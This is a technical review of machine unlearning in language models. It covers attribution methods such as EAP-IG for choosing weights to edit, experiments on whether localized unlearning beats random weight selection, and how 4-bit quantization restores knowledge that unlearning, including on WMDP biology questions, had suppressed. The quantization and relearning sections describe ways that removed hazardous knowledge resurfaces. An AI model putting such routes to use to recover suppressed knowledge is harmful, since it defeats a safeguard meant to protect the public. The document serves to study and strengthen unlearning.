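$$\text{score}(u,v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

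5. Build a circuit from the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative.

If the activation in the example rises evenly along the path, its values with five blended inputs are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying this average by the difference of −2 gives an estimated change in confidence of −0.8, close to the true change of −1.

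The straight line runs only between the input embeddings, while activations deeper in the model can follow a curved path as the input changes. A related method instead draws a straight line between each component's two outputs, but Hanna and colleagues found that it was slower and performed about as well.

A circuit should also pass a test of *faithfulness*. The experimenter replaces the activations on every edge outside the circuit with activations from corrupted prompts and checks whether the model still performs the task. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on corrupted prompts. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that contained 1–2% of the edges and scored at least 0.85.

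They tested six tasks on GPT-2 small. For matching a verb to its subject, EAP's circuits failed completely below 1,000 edges, but EAP-IG's did not. For naming the country of a given capital, EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP's at every size. Neither method always matched activation patching. When the model had to identify the recipient in sentences like "John gave a bottle of milk to", both levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits from activation patching exceeded 0.8.

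*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared EAP-IG with EAP-GP, a newer variant intended to handle levelling-off better. EAP-IG performed better on the same recipient task, with an area under the faithfulness curve of 0.87, compared with −0.97 for EAP-GP.

### A published circuit for biology questions

In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used EAP-IG to choose which weights to change when unlearning WMDP's biology questions. Their main model was the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The clean prompt was a multiple-choice question followed by the right answer. The corrupted prompt had a wrong answer in the same position, with padding to make the lengths equal.

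They averaged the absolute score of each edge over 50 questions, using 5 integration steps, which took about 20 minutes on one GPU. They then summed the scores of all edges leading into each MLP and ranked the 32 MLPs by the total. The top five were in layers 30, 14, 31, 19 and 29 (counting from 0), which include the model's last three layers. The next five were in layers 15, 20, 16, 21 and 17. The top five stayed the same with 20 questions instead of 50 and with 3 steps instead of 5. Their unlearning method, MANSU, trains only the MLPs it selects this way.

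Sadhu and colleagues call these five MLPs a circuit, but the selection is much coarser than the circuits of Hanna and colleagues. The five MLPs contain 881 million weights, or 11% of the model. (The paper also gives the circuit's size as 3.2%, which it explains as the share of weights that still differ from the original at the end of the procedure.) The MLPs include 71,680 neurons, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between neurons in the same layer. The procedure selects a fixed number of MLPs without requiring them to pass a faithfulness test. It also leaves out attention, although Sadhu and colleagues cite evidence that Qwen models, the other family they study, store some facts in attention layers.

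The stability of the ranking shows that the measurement is repeatable, but the choice of prompts limits what it can detect. In a model like Llama, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the two prompts are identical up to the answer, as the description implies, their activations on the question are also identical. The difference $z'_u - z_u$ is then zero at those tokens, so they contribute nothing to any score, and the ranking would reflect only how the model processes the answer and anything after it. If an MLP recalled facts about a virus while processing its name in the question, that recall would not count toward the MLP's rank.

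Meng and colleagues found that MLPs in the middle layers store facts, with the strongest effect at layer 15 of 48. Sadhu and colleagues describe this finding as being about later MLPs and consistent with the high ranking of layers 29 to 31. Layers 14 to 21, which contain seven of the top ten MLPs, fit it better.

### Causing an answer and storing a fact

A component can cause an answer without containing the fact behind it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They identified three stages:

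1. The early MLPs add many facts about Beats Music to the hidden state at the last token of its name.
2. Information about the relation, ownership, moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers extract "Apple" from the enriched hidden state and carry it to the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

The answer depends on the transfer in the third stage. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. But an attention head that extracts owners can do so for many companies. Disabling it would suppress the answer to this prompt but leave "Apple" in the hidden state at "Beats Music", where other heads could still extract it if someone worded the question differently.

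The division of labour is not absolute. Geva and colleagues also found that the extracting heads often encode links between subjects and their attributes in their own weights. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that some heads extract facts that are not needed to answer the prompt.

Patching a hidden state also can't show which weights produced its content. The state after layer 15, for example, contains contributions from all earlier layers. If restoring it brings back the answer, the necessary information was present at that point, but any of those layers may have supplied it.

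Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then overwrote each with a false one using ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues that changes one matrix in a single MLP. They repeated the edit at different layers. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the tracing result for that fact and layer raised this to 94.8%.

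Hase and colleagues also tested whether the tracing results were more useful for erasing facts than for replacing them. Across all the editing tasks and methods they tried, including erasure, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues found that ROME worked more than 96% of the time on average at every layer they tested except the last. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. That would be enough to make the model give a new answer, but it is a problem for unlearning because the model may stop giving the old answer while the weights that supplied it remain unchanged.

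### Editing where the model looks facts up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used the stages that Geva and colleagues described to choose which weights to train. They compared two approaches to localization. *Output tracing* scores components by their effect on the final answer, and includes causal tracing and attribution patching, a fast gradient-based approximation of activation patching. *Fact lookup* selects the MLPs that first add the fact to the hidden state. They expected output tracing to favor the components that extract facts, and training those components would leave the facts themselves in the model.

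They ran the comparison on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B with two sets of facts. One covered 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. The other came from CounterFact, a collection of miscellaneous facts that Meng and colleagues created to test edits.

For the athletes, Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers with *probes*, simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of the other two models, so they selected the MLPs in those layers.

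The answers in CounterFact are too varied for such classifiers. For these facts, they used *path patching*, in which a swapped activation can affect only one chosen later component. They first identified the attention heads and MLPs that directly affect the answer and treated these as the extraction mechanism. They then selected the MLPs with the largest effect on the answer through that mechanism.

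Guo and colleagues trained the same number of weights whether they selected them by fact lookup, by output tracing or at random. For comparison, they also trained all MLPs and the entire model. In every case the loss included terms for the facts to keep and for ordinary text.

#### Rephrased questions and side effects

In the unlearning experiment, the models had to forget which athletes play basketball. Training used prompts of the form "Fact: [athlete] plays the sport of". The test then asked about the same athletes in multiple-choice form, with golf as a fourth option. The results were as follows:

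| Weights trained | Basketball players, training prompt (lower is better) | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
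| Entire model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching failed most clearly. The model never answered "basketball" to the training prompt but still chose it 77% of the time in the multiple-choice test. With fact lookup, the rate was 11%.

The advantage over training the entire model is much less clear. Guessing among four options would give 25%, and both the entire-model and all-MLP results are close to that. The model that scores 11% chooses basketball less often than a model without the knowledge would. Fact lookup did somewhat better on general ability, scoring 1.8 points higher on MMLU than training the entire model.

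The result for random components is hard to interpret because that model had barely forgotten anything, even on the training prompt. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for fact lookup, causal tracing and the entire model, but reused the causal-tracing settings for attribution patching and random components.

Most of their other experiments replaced facts instead of removing them. One trained the models to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. Only the fact-lookup edits carried over meaningfully to the multiple-choice test, where their accuracy was more than 40% higher than that of the other localization methods. In another experiment, which reassigned every player of one sport to golf, most methods performed about equally well, with fact lookup slightly ahead on multiple choice.

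On CounterFact, fact lookup again gave the best multiple-choice results and altered fewer similar facts that should have stayed the same. It also did best on paraphrased prompts, except that random components did better when the models learned 64 new facts in four batches.

#### Relearning

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the original facts were easy to restore. They took the models that had learned wrong sports for some athletes, retrained them briefly on the true sports of half of those athletes, and tested them on the other half. If an edit merely hides facts, retraining on some of them may restore the rest.

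Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the untrained half after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after fact-lookup edits. However, in the full results in the appendix, training the entire model, all MLPs, random components or random MLPs was competitive with fact lookup. The experiment is therefore better evidence against causal tracing than for fact lookup.

Results on the other tasks did not distinguish the methods. On CounterFact, models recovered at most 7% of the facts under every method. When all the athletes in one sport had been reassigned to golf, every model recovered completely, because retraining on half of the athletes reveals the answer for the rest.

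#### What remained inside the models

Probes on the edited models supported the idea that output tracing leaves facts in place. After edits guided by output tracing, probes in the early layers could still identify the athletes' original sports with almost 100% accuracy. Their accuracy was lower after fact-lookup edits than after edits using any other method. This difference is partly due to the architecture, since changing layer 20 cannot affect layer 8's output. Still, the probes' success after output-tracing edits means that the fact remains available to any later component that can use it.

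Evidence is mixed on whether output tracing selects the extraction mechanism. For 16 CounterFact facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and only 9% of those in the lookup MLPs. Causal tracing selected 30% of the extraction weights and 36% of the lookup weights, so a preference for the extraction mechanism does not explain its poor results, or at least not fully.

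#### Which kinds of localization helped

Fact lookup was the only kind of localization that Guo and colleagues found helpful. It requires a researcher to work out the stages of recall and then choose MLPs by their effect on an intermediate stage. Causal tracing and attribution patching often did no better than training the entire model, and sometimes did worse. Restricting both methods to MLPs did not make them as effective as fact lookup.

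Sadhu and colleagues describe the study by Guo and colleagues as a negative result about gradient saliency and argue that EAP-IG is stronger because it uses causal patching. But causal tracing, which patches activations directly, was among the methods that failed in that study. Guo and colleagues didn't test EAP-IG, though they classify edge attribution patching, the method it extends, as output tracing. They found the lookup layers in Llama-3-8B to be layers 2 to 8, none of which is among the ten layers that EAP-IG ranked highest in Llama-3.1-8B. Facts about viruses may sit in different layers from facts about athletes, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the published circuit misses the stored knowledge. Probes or path patching on the biology questions could help determine whether it does.

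## Does it matter which weights are changed?

Localized unlearning assumes that training the weights that store a piece of knowledge removes more of it, and does less damage, than training the same number of weights elsewhere. A localized method that works well does not confirm this, because training other weights might have worked equally well. Hase and colleagues made this point about model editing, where researchers often check a localization by editing the place it identifies. In their experiments, edits at layer 6 of GPT-J worked slightly less well for facts that causal tracing placed more strongly in that layer (a correlation of −0.13). They found almost no relationship at most other layers.

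A fair test needs two runs that differ only in which weights can change. Lee and colleagues ran such comparisons for unlearning on the 10% split of TOFU, using instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B.

### Measuring forgetting and damage together

Every unlearning run trades forgetting against damage to the model. If experimenters stop one method earlier than another, any difference in the results may only reflect the stopping points. Lee and colleagues therefore trained each model until it had forgotten almost everything, then blended its weights with the original ones in steps of 5%. This gave a series of models ranging from no unlearning to nearly complete unlearning, and they summarized each series with two scores.

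The first score, AUES, uses *extraction strength*. This is the share of an answer that the model can complete by itself:

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}$$

Here *k* is the length of the shortest opening of the answer *y* from which the model produces the rest exactly. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.75. AUES is the area under the curve of retention (ES on the retain set) against forgetting (1 − ES on the forget set), plotted for all the blended models. A method that forgot everything without losing any retention would score 1.

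The other score, MU95, is the logarithm of TOFU's forget quality at the point where model utility has fallen to 95% of its original value. Values closer to zero are better.

### Localization scores against random selection

Lee and colleagues used NPO to train the 10% of value vectors that each localization method ranked highest, and compared the results with those from training a random 10%, averaged over three random selections.

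| Value vectors trained | Llama AUES | Llama MU95 | OLMo2 AUES | OLMo2 MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activation score | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |

Random selection came first in every column. Its lead over WAGLE in Llama's AUES is smaller than the standard deviation between random selections (0.005), but most of the other gaps are much larger than that.

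None of these models had forgotten much at the MU95 point. Even if the logarithms are natural, −14.13 gives a p-value below one in a million, whereas meaningful forgetting on TOFU usually requires at least 0.05. MU95 therefore ranks the models by their degree of partial forgetting.

The vectors selected by WAGLE or the activation score apparently had more influence on the forget-set answers than random vectors did. Lee and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until forgetting was nearly complete, which took 6 × 10⁻⁵ for random vectors but only 10⁻⁵ for the selected ones. The selected vectors must have had a similar influence on other answers, because the trade-off did not improve.

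Three further experiments on Llama compared WAGLE with random selection under different conditions:

| Change to the experiment | Random AUES | WAGLE AUES | Random MU95 | WAGLE MU95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of value vectors | 0.521 | 0.526 | −14.34 | −16.82 |
| RMU instead of NPO | 0.493 | 0.498 | −18.95 | −19.15 |
| 80% of individual weights | 0.536 | 0.532 | −11.40 | −13.54 |

The last row follows WAGLE's original design. It is a weak test of whether it matters which weights are changed, because a random 80% of the weights will include about 80% of the ones WAGLE selects.

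*Storage Is Not Strategy* (Qian, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on TOFU with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Each model's score was its forgetting minus the damage to its other abilities. Random selection beat WAGLE by 0.13 with NPO and by 0.29 with SimNPO, and also beat MemFlex and activation scores. The paper's own selection method, which estimates the effect of the planned update on each value vector, beat random selection by less than 0.01.

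### Planting the knowledge in a known place

These results could simply mean that current methods fail to find the right weights. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the knowledge would go:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set alone, with all weights free to change. This is the retrained model.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the forget set, so that everything the model learned from it went into that region.
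3. They unlearned the forget set by training either the planted region (the "Oracle" run) or another random 10% that did not overlap with it (the "Random" run).

The Oracle run has an advantage because the model differs from the retrained one only in the planted vectors, so restoring their earlier values would achieve perfect unlearning. The other region may not contain such a solution.

The experiment used NPO, RMU, WGA, and direct preference optimization (DPO) as forget losses. WGA is a version of gradient ascent that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently. DPO here trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the real answer. The table gives the average AUES over five seeds.

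| Loss | Llama, Random | Llama, Oracle | p-value | OLMo2, Random | OLMo2, Oracle | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.61 | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.64 |
| NPO | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.71 | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.66 | 0.561 | 0.568 | 0.36 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.37 | 0.437 | 0.439 | 0.62 |

Across both scores, the Oracle run did better in nine of the sixteen comparisons and worse in seven, and every p-value was above 0.3. The result was similar on LUME, a set of 2,025 synthetic personal records, where AUES was 0.482 for Oracle and 0.473 for Random (p = 0.44, three seeds).

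Two methods can differ even when the p-value is high, so it matters how large a difference the experiment could have missed. For NPO on Llama, an Oracle advantage of more than about 0.02 in AUES is unlikely given the variation between seeds. By comparison, random selection beat MemFlex by 0.074 on OLMo2. MU95 is much noisier, so an Oracle advantage of three units would still fit the data for the same model and loss.

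### Matching the outputs of each layer

One possible explanation is that the forget losses give training too little guidance because they measure only the model's final output. Many different weight changes can alter that output in the same way, so training may never reach the simple solution of restoring the planted vectors.

Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the forget loss with a more direct one, the squared distance between each layer's MLP output and the output of the same MLP in the retrained model. This is useful only as a diagnostic, since anyone who has the retrained model doesn't need to unlearn. On Llama, three random regions reproduced the retrained model's outputs about as well as the planted region did in a single Oracle run.

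The MLP formula shows how this is possible. Suppose planting changed each value vector $v_i$ in the planted region by $\delta_i$. Changes $\Delta v_j$ in another region cancel the effect on a layer's output if

$$\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{other region}} m_j\, \Delta v_j = -\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{planted region}} m_i\, \delta_i$$

Restoring the planted vectors removes the effect of the planting for every input. Changes to other weights leave the planted vectors as they were and only need to cancel the effect approximately, for text that draws on the planted facts. A random 10% subset provides about 1,400 value vectors per layer that training can adjust to do this. Neither AUES nor MU95 measures whether brief retraining could undo the cancellation.

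Lee and colleagues concede that they artificially confined the facts to a small region, and that their findings may not apply to models trained with all their weights free to change. They chose a region size of 10% partly to reduce this problem, because models trained only in that region learned the forget set about as well as models with all their weights trained.

### Contrary evidence from MANSU

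Sadhu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with MANSU, which trains the five MLPs that EAP-IG ranks highest and then enlarges the small changes so they survive 4-bit rounding. They repeated the procedure with five randomly chosen MLPs and with the five that EAP-IG ranked lowest. In each case they trained Llama-3.1-8B to forget WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 0.25.

| MLPs trained | Biology, forget set (lower is better) | Biology, retain set | MMLU |
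|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.603 |
| Five highest-ranked | 0.430 | 0.523 | 0.573 |
| Five random | 0.500 | 0.471 | 0.470 |
| Five lowest-ranked | 0.551 | 0.441 | 0.451 |

Updating the highest-ranked MLPs caused more forgetting and less damage, so the choice of stopping point cannot explain the difference. Updating the lowest-ranked MLPs gave the worst results on every measure, as expected if the ranking matters.

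The random result comes from a single seed, however, which makes it one draw from 201,376 possible sets of five MLPs. The number of test questions is also small. Sadhu and colleagues describe a fixed sample of 100 forget questions and 400 MMLU questions. With 100 questions, the difference between 0.430 and 0.500 is seven answers, about one standard error. The MMLU difference is nearly three standard errors and much harder to attribute to chance. (The sample sizes do not quite fit the table: accuracy on 100 questions is always a whole percentage, so one run could not produce 0.551.)

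The gap in MMLU may instead reflect tuning. Sadhu and colleagues also tried other numbers of MLPs from the top of the same ranking:

| Highest-ranked MLPs trained | Biology, forget set | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.511 | 0.498 |
| 5 | 0.430 | 0.573 |
| 10 | 0.381 | 0.469 |
| 15 | 0.362 | 0.441 |

Only training the default five MLPs kept MMLU close to its original value. Training three of those five changed fewer weights but did more damage, with results close to those for five random MLPs. If location protected MMLU, training three well-chosen MLPs should have protected it too. Training the ten highest-ranked MLPs did produce more forgetting than training five random ones at the same MMLU, but the ten contain twice as many weights.

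Sadhu and colleagues also cite their own measure of structural change, circuit attribution divergence, which measures how far the attribution scores in the circuit have moved. It fell from 1.143 to 0.743 when they trained random MLPs. If the circuit is the one EAP-IG selected, training other MLPs will move those scores less, whether or not the model forgets.

### Was the attribution too weak?

Sadhu and colleagues call their random-layer result a direct rebuttal of Lee and colleagues. They object that Lee and colleagues, like Guo and colleagues, used gradient saliency for attribution, which can select weights that are sensitive to small changes but do not cause a particular answer.

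This may explain why WAGLE and MemFlex did no better than random selection, but it cannot explain the result of the planted-knowledge experiment, which used no attribution method. Lee and colleagues chose the region before the model saw the facts, so even a perfect attribution method could only have returned the region that the Oracle run already used.

Sadhu and colleagues add that the negative studies tested open-ended generation, whereas theirs tested factual recall. TOFU's answers are free text, but its questions are factual ones about authors.

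### Differences between the experiments

The two sets of results can both be right because the experiments varied different things. In the planted-knowledge experiment, both regions were random samples of value vectors from the whole model, so they had the same mix of early and late layers. MANSU's control runs trained different layers. Its five highest-ranked MLPs include those in the last three layers, where a change passes through few or no later layers. Some layers may therefore be better places to intervene regardless of where the knowledge is. Training random neurons within MANSU's chosen layers, or choosing layers by depth alone, would help separate the effect of a layer's position from the effect of where the knowledge is.

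The facts also differed in how the models acquired them. Llama learned its biology facts in pretraining, which could distribute them anywhere in the model, while Lee and colleagues planted new facts in randomly chosen vectors. Pretraining might store facts in specialized components, and training those components might then do less damage to the rest of the model. Random planting removes any such specialization, so the experiment cannot test for it.

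Finally, the amounts differed. Lee and colleagues trained about 188 million weights in Llama, while MANSU's five MLPs contain 881 million.

### A second test with planted knowledge

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted knowledge more realistically and came to a more favourable view of localization. They continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of invented people. Training on the ordinary text could change every weight, but training on the personal details could change only assigned weights, scattered at random across most of the model. They divided the people into six groups, each with its own 5% of the eligible weights, and later tried to remove the details of three groups.

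Their "OracleGrad" method trains only the weights assigned to those three groups, using gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set. When the 7-billion-parameter model had to forget email addresses, the results were as follows:

| Method | Forget-set tokens still correct | Retain-set tokens correct | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
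| SimNPO, all weights | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
| MemFlex | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

OracleGrad did much less damage than SimNPO. It also leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses after retraining on other people's details, but it was no more resistant than SimNPO for numerical details such as phone numbers.

The MemFlex results complicate the claim that it matters which weights are changed. MemFlex matched OracleGrad in all three columns, yet its weight changes were no larger in the assigned weights than elsewhere. However, it leaked many more email addresses than OracleGrad after retraining, and it gave almost no probability to the correct retain-set answers.

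OracleGrad also differs from the other methods in its loss and in how many weights it trains. Boglioni and colleagues do not report training an equally large random set of weights with the same loss, which was the central comparison in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. The OracleGrad results therefore show that training the right weights works well, but not that training other weights would have worked less well.

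### A good place to edit may not be where the knowledge is

Qian and colleagues did include random selection when they tested ten ways of choosing value vectors on LACUNA's larger model. This time it did badly. It ranked ninth with NPO, scoring 5.11 compared with 6.54 for the best method, and last with SimNPO, scoring 1.04 compared with 1.75.

This advantage probably doesn't come from finding the assigned weights. LACUNA scatters them individually, so nearly every value vector contains about the same share, although training may have changed some vectors more than others. The best choice also depended on the forget loss. Projected Causal, a method based on causal effects, came first with NPO and eighth with SimNPO, even though the knowledge was in the same place in both cases.

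In a separate experiment, Qian and colleagues planted facts in either the ordinary weights of Qwen2.5-7B or a low-rank adapter. A localization score distinguished the two almost perfectly (an AUC of 0.98, where 1 is perfect). They then unlearned each fact in both places, training about six million parameters each time. The adapter gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts, whereas the place where a fact was stored was the better place to remove it for only 17, about what chance would predict. Adapters and ordinary weights change a model in different ways, so the comparison involves more than location.

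## Why 4-bit quantization can undo unlearning

Language models usually store each weight as a 16-bit number. Post-training quantization saves memory by replacing every weight in a trained model with the nearest of a few permitted values and storing only the index of that value. A 4-bit index allows only 16 values, compared with 256 for an 8-bit index, but it reduces the model's memory to about a quarter of the original. People who run open models on their own hardware routinely quantize them, so the model they use may differ from the one whose unlearning the developer tested.

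### Rounding to a grid

In the simplest scheme, the permitted values are evenly spaced. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues write it as

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where *N* is the number of bits and the maximum is taken over a group of weights. All the weights that round to the same value form a bin, and Δ is the bin width. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.08 and unlearning lowers another weight from 0.0230 to 0.0226:

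| | 4 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bin width | 0.01 | 0.000625 |
| Stored value before unlearning | 0.02 | 0.023125 |
| Stored value after unlearning | 0.02 | 0.0225 |

At 4 bits the change disappears. At 8 bits, where the bins are 16 times narrower, it survives.

Because the largest weight sets the bin width, a single outlier makes the grid coarser for its whole group. Quantizers therefore often divide a weight matrix into small blocks, each with its own scale. NF4, a 4-bit format that Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses blocks of 64 weights. It divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, which puts the results between −1 and 1, and rounds them to the nearest of 16 levels:

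| Level | Gap to next level | Level | Gap to next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0000 | 0.3038 | 0.0796 | 0.0813 |
| −0.6962 | 0.1711 | 0.1609 | 0.0852 |
| −0.5251 | 0.1302 | 0.2461 | 0.0918 |
| −0.3949 | 0.1105 | 0.3379 | 0.1028 |
| −0.2844 | 0.0997 | 0.4407 | 0.1219 |
| −0.1848 | 0.0937 | 0.5626 | 0.1603 |
| −0.0911 | 0.0911 | 0.7230 | 0.2770 |
| 0 | 0.0796 | 1.0000 | – |

The levels are closest together near zero because most weights are small. The smallest gap is 0.0796 of the scale, just above zero, and the largest is 0.3038, at the negative end. In a block whose largest weight is 0.05, these gaps are 0.004 and 0.015. The boundary between two bins lies halfway between their levels, so the bin around zero runs from −0.0455 to 0.0398 of the scale.

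### The reversal experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested GA and NPO, each in three versions: alone, with training on the retain set, and with the KL term. They applied these six methods to MUSE's News and Books models at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, then quantized the unlearned models by rounding each weight to the nearest permitted value. The table shows VerbMem, MUSE's score for verbatim recall of the forget set.

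| Model | News: 16-bit / 8-bit / 4-bit | Books: 16-bit / 8-bit / 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 / 40.8 / 34.2 | 99.8 / 99.0 / 85.3 |
| Retrained | 20.8 / – / 18.5 | 14.3 / – / 13.6 |
| GA | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| GA + retain training | 0 / 0 / 25.0 | 0 / 0.8 / 17.9 |
| GA + KL | 14.1 / 15.3 / 33.8 | 13.0 / 12.4 / 75.6 |
| NPO | 0 / 0 / 16.2 | 0 / 0 / 7.0 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.3 / 0.1 / 33.2 | 0.4 / 0.9 / 66.0 |
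| NPO + KL | 16.6 / 17.0 / 34.1 | 12.4 / 11.7 / 70.9 |

Quantizing the unlearned models to 8 bits changed their scores by at most 1.2 points. At 4 bits, every method with a retain loss scored above the retrained model, and most scored close to the quantized original. GA without a retain loss stayed at zero only because it had destroyed the model.

Quantization restored knowledge the model was meant to keep, as well as the text it was meant to forget. After NPO with the KL term, the 4-bit News model scored 48.8 on questions about articles it should keep, compared with 33.3 before quantization and 48.2 for the 4-bit original. Its PrivLeak score of −99.8 was also identical to the original's. The effect was more extreme for RMU on Books, where quantization raised the retain score from 0 to 41.8 and VerbMem from 14.2 to 50.5.

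More elaborate quantizers did not help. GPTQ adjusts weights to compensate for rounding errors, and AWQ protects the weights that most affect the output. Both use sample text, usually general text, to determine what to preserve. On News, the four methods with a retain loss had VerbMem scores of 24.8 to 33.7 with these quantizers, compared with 25.0 to 34.1 with plain rounding.

On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, the effect varied more. Quantizing to 4 bits raised the score on questions about the people to be forgotten from 27.6 to 49.3 for the model unlearned with GA, but only from 36.1 to 42.7 for the one unlearned with NPO. The original model scored 76.4.

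### What 21% and 83% measure

Zhang and colleagues report that methods with a retain loss kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. The first percentage is relative to the original model, and the second is relative to the quantized original. For GA with the KL term on Books, the unlearned model's VerbMem was 13.0 and the original's was 99.8, which gives 13%. After quantization, the unlearned model's VerbMem was 75.6 and the original's was 85.3, which gives 89%. Dividing 75.6 by the unquantized original's 99.8 would give 76%.

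The reversal is large with either denominator, since the retrained model scored only 14.3 before quantization and 13.6 after. The method's full-precision score is less certain, because it is 23.8 instead of 13.0 in a later experiment in the same paper, although the 4-bit score is the same.

The retrained model is even more important for interpreting the averages. The next table averages VerbMem and the forget-set question score over both datasets and the four methods with a retain loss. These averages are recalculated from the published scores and are close, but not identical, to the published 21% and 83%.

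| | 16-bit score ÷ 16-bit original | 4-bit score ÷ 4-bit original | 4-bit score ÷ 16-bit original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned models | 23% | 86% | 62% |
| Retrained models | 38% | 50% | 36% |

By this measure, models that never saw the forget set "retain" 38% of it through guesses and common phrasing. The unlearned models were below that level before quantization and far above it afterward. The 86% at 4 bits should therefore be compared with 50%, not with zero.

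The denominator for News is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report a VerbMem of 34.2 for the 4-bit original, but two later studies, *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), measured about 46. If 46 is right for Zhang and colleagues' set-up, their percentages overstate recovery on News.

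### The same-bin argument

Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal in five steps:

1. Unlearning uses small learning rates, typically 10⁻⁵ or less, and retain losses that discourage large changes. Pretraining for Llama 3 8B, by comparison, used a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴.
2. The weights therefore change very little.
3. Most weights stay in the same 4-bit bin as before.
4. The quantized unlearned model is therefore nearly the same as the quantized original.
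5. The quantized original still has the knowledge, so the quantized unlearned model has it too.

The narrower bins at 8 bits would explain why the knowledge doesn't return at that precision. The argument also motivates SURE, the same researchers' method of making larger updates in selected modules.

The experiment supports the last two steps well. The quantized unlearned models resemble the quantized original on nearly every measure, and the original keeps most of its knowledge at 4 bits. The claim that small updates cause this resemblance is less well supported.

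Fine-tuning is a more useful comparison for the learning rate than pretraining. MUSE taught the models the articles and novels by fine-tuning them for five epochs at 10⁻⁵, the same rate that Zhang and colleagues used for unlearning. That knowledge survived quantization. At 4 bits, the original model scored 85.3 on Books, compared with 13.6 for the model that never saw the novels. Unless fine-tuning produced much larger changes than unlearning at the same rate, a small learning rate cannot explain why quantization undid only the unlearning.

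Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, checked the third step directly. They applied GA with retain training to the News model and counted how many weights stayed in the same bin. With a separate grid for each weight matrix, the share was 99.94% at 4 bits. They took this as confirmation of the same-bin argument, but the share at 8 bits was also 99.00%, and forgotten knowledge hardly returns at 8 bits. A model can evidently keep 99% of its weights in the same bins and still behave as if it had forgotten. (Their bins are much wider than those of block formats such as NF4, so the exact percentages do not carry over.)

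Mishra and Mehreen's remedy trains the model's output scores to differ from the original's by a minimum margin, which they expect to force weights across bin boundaries. It did not prevent the reversal on News, where VerbMem at 4 bits ranged from 24.2 to 37.0 across ten settings, compared with 24.4 without the margin.

### How often a small update crosses a boundary

Zhang and colleagues write that a weight change must exceed the bin width to show up after quantization. A change that large guarantees that the weight crosses a bin boundary, but a weight close to a boundary can cross with a much smaller change. In the earlier example, an update of −0.0004 had no effect on a weight of 0.0230 at 4 bits. The same update takes a weight of 0.0252 to 0.0248, which lowers its stored value from 0.03 to 0.02, a change 25 times the size of the update.

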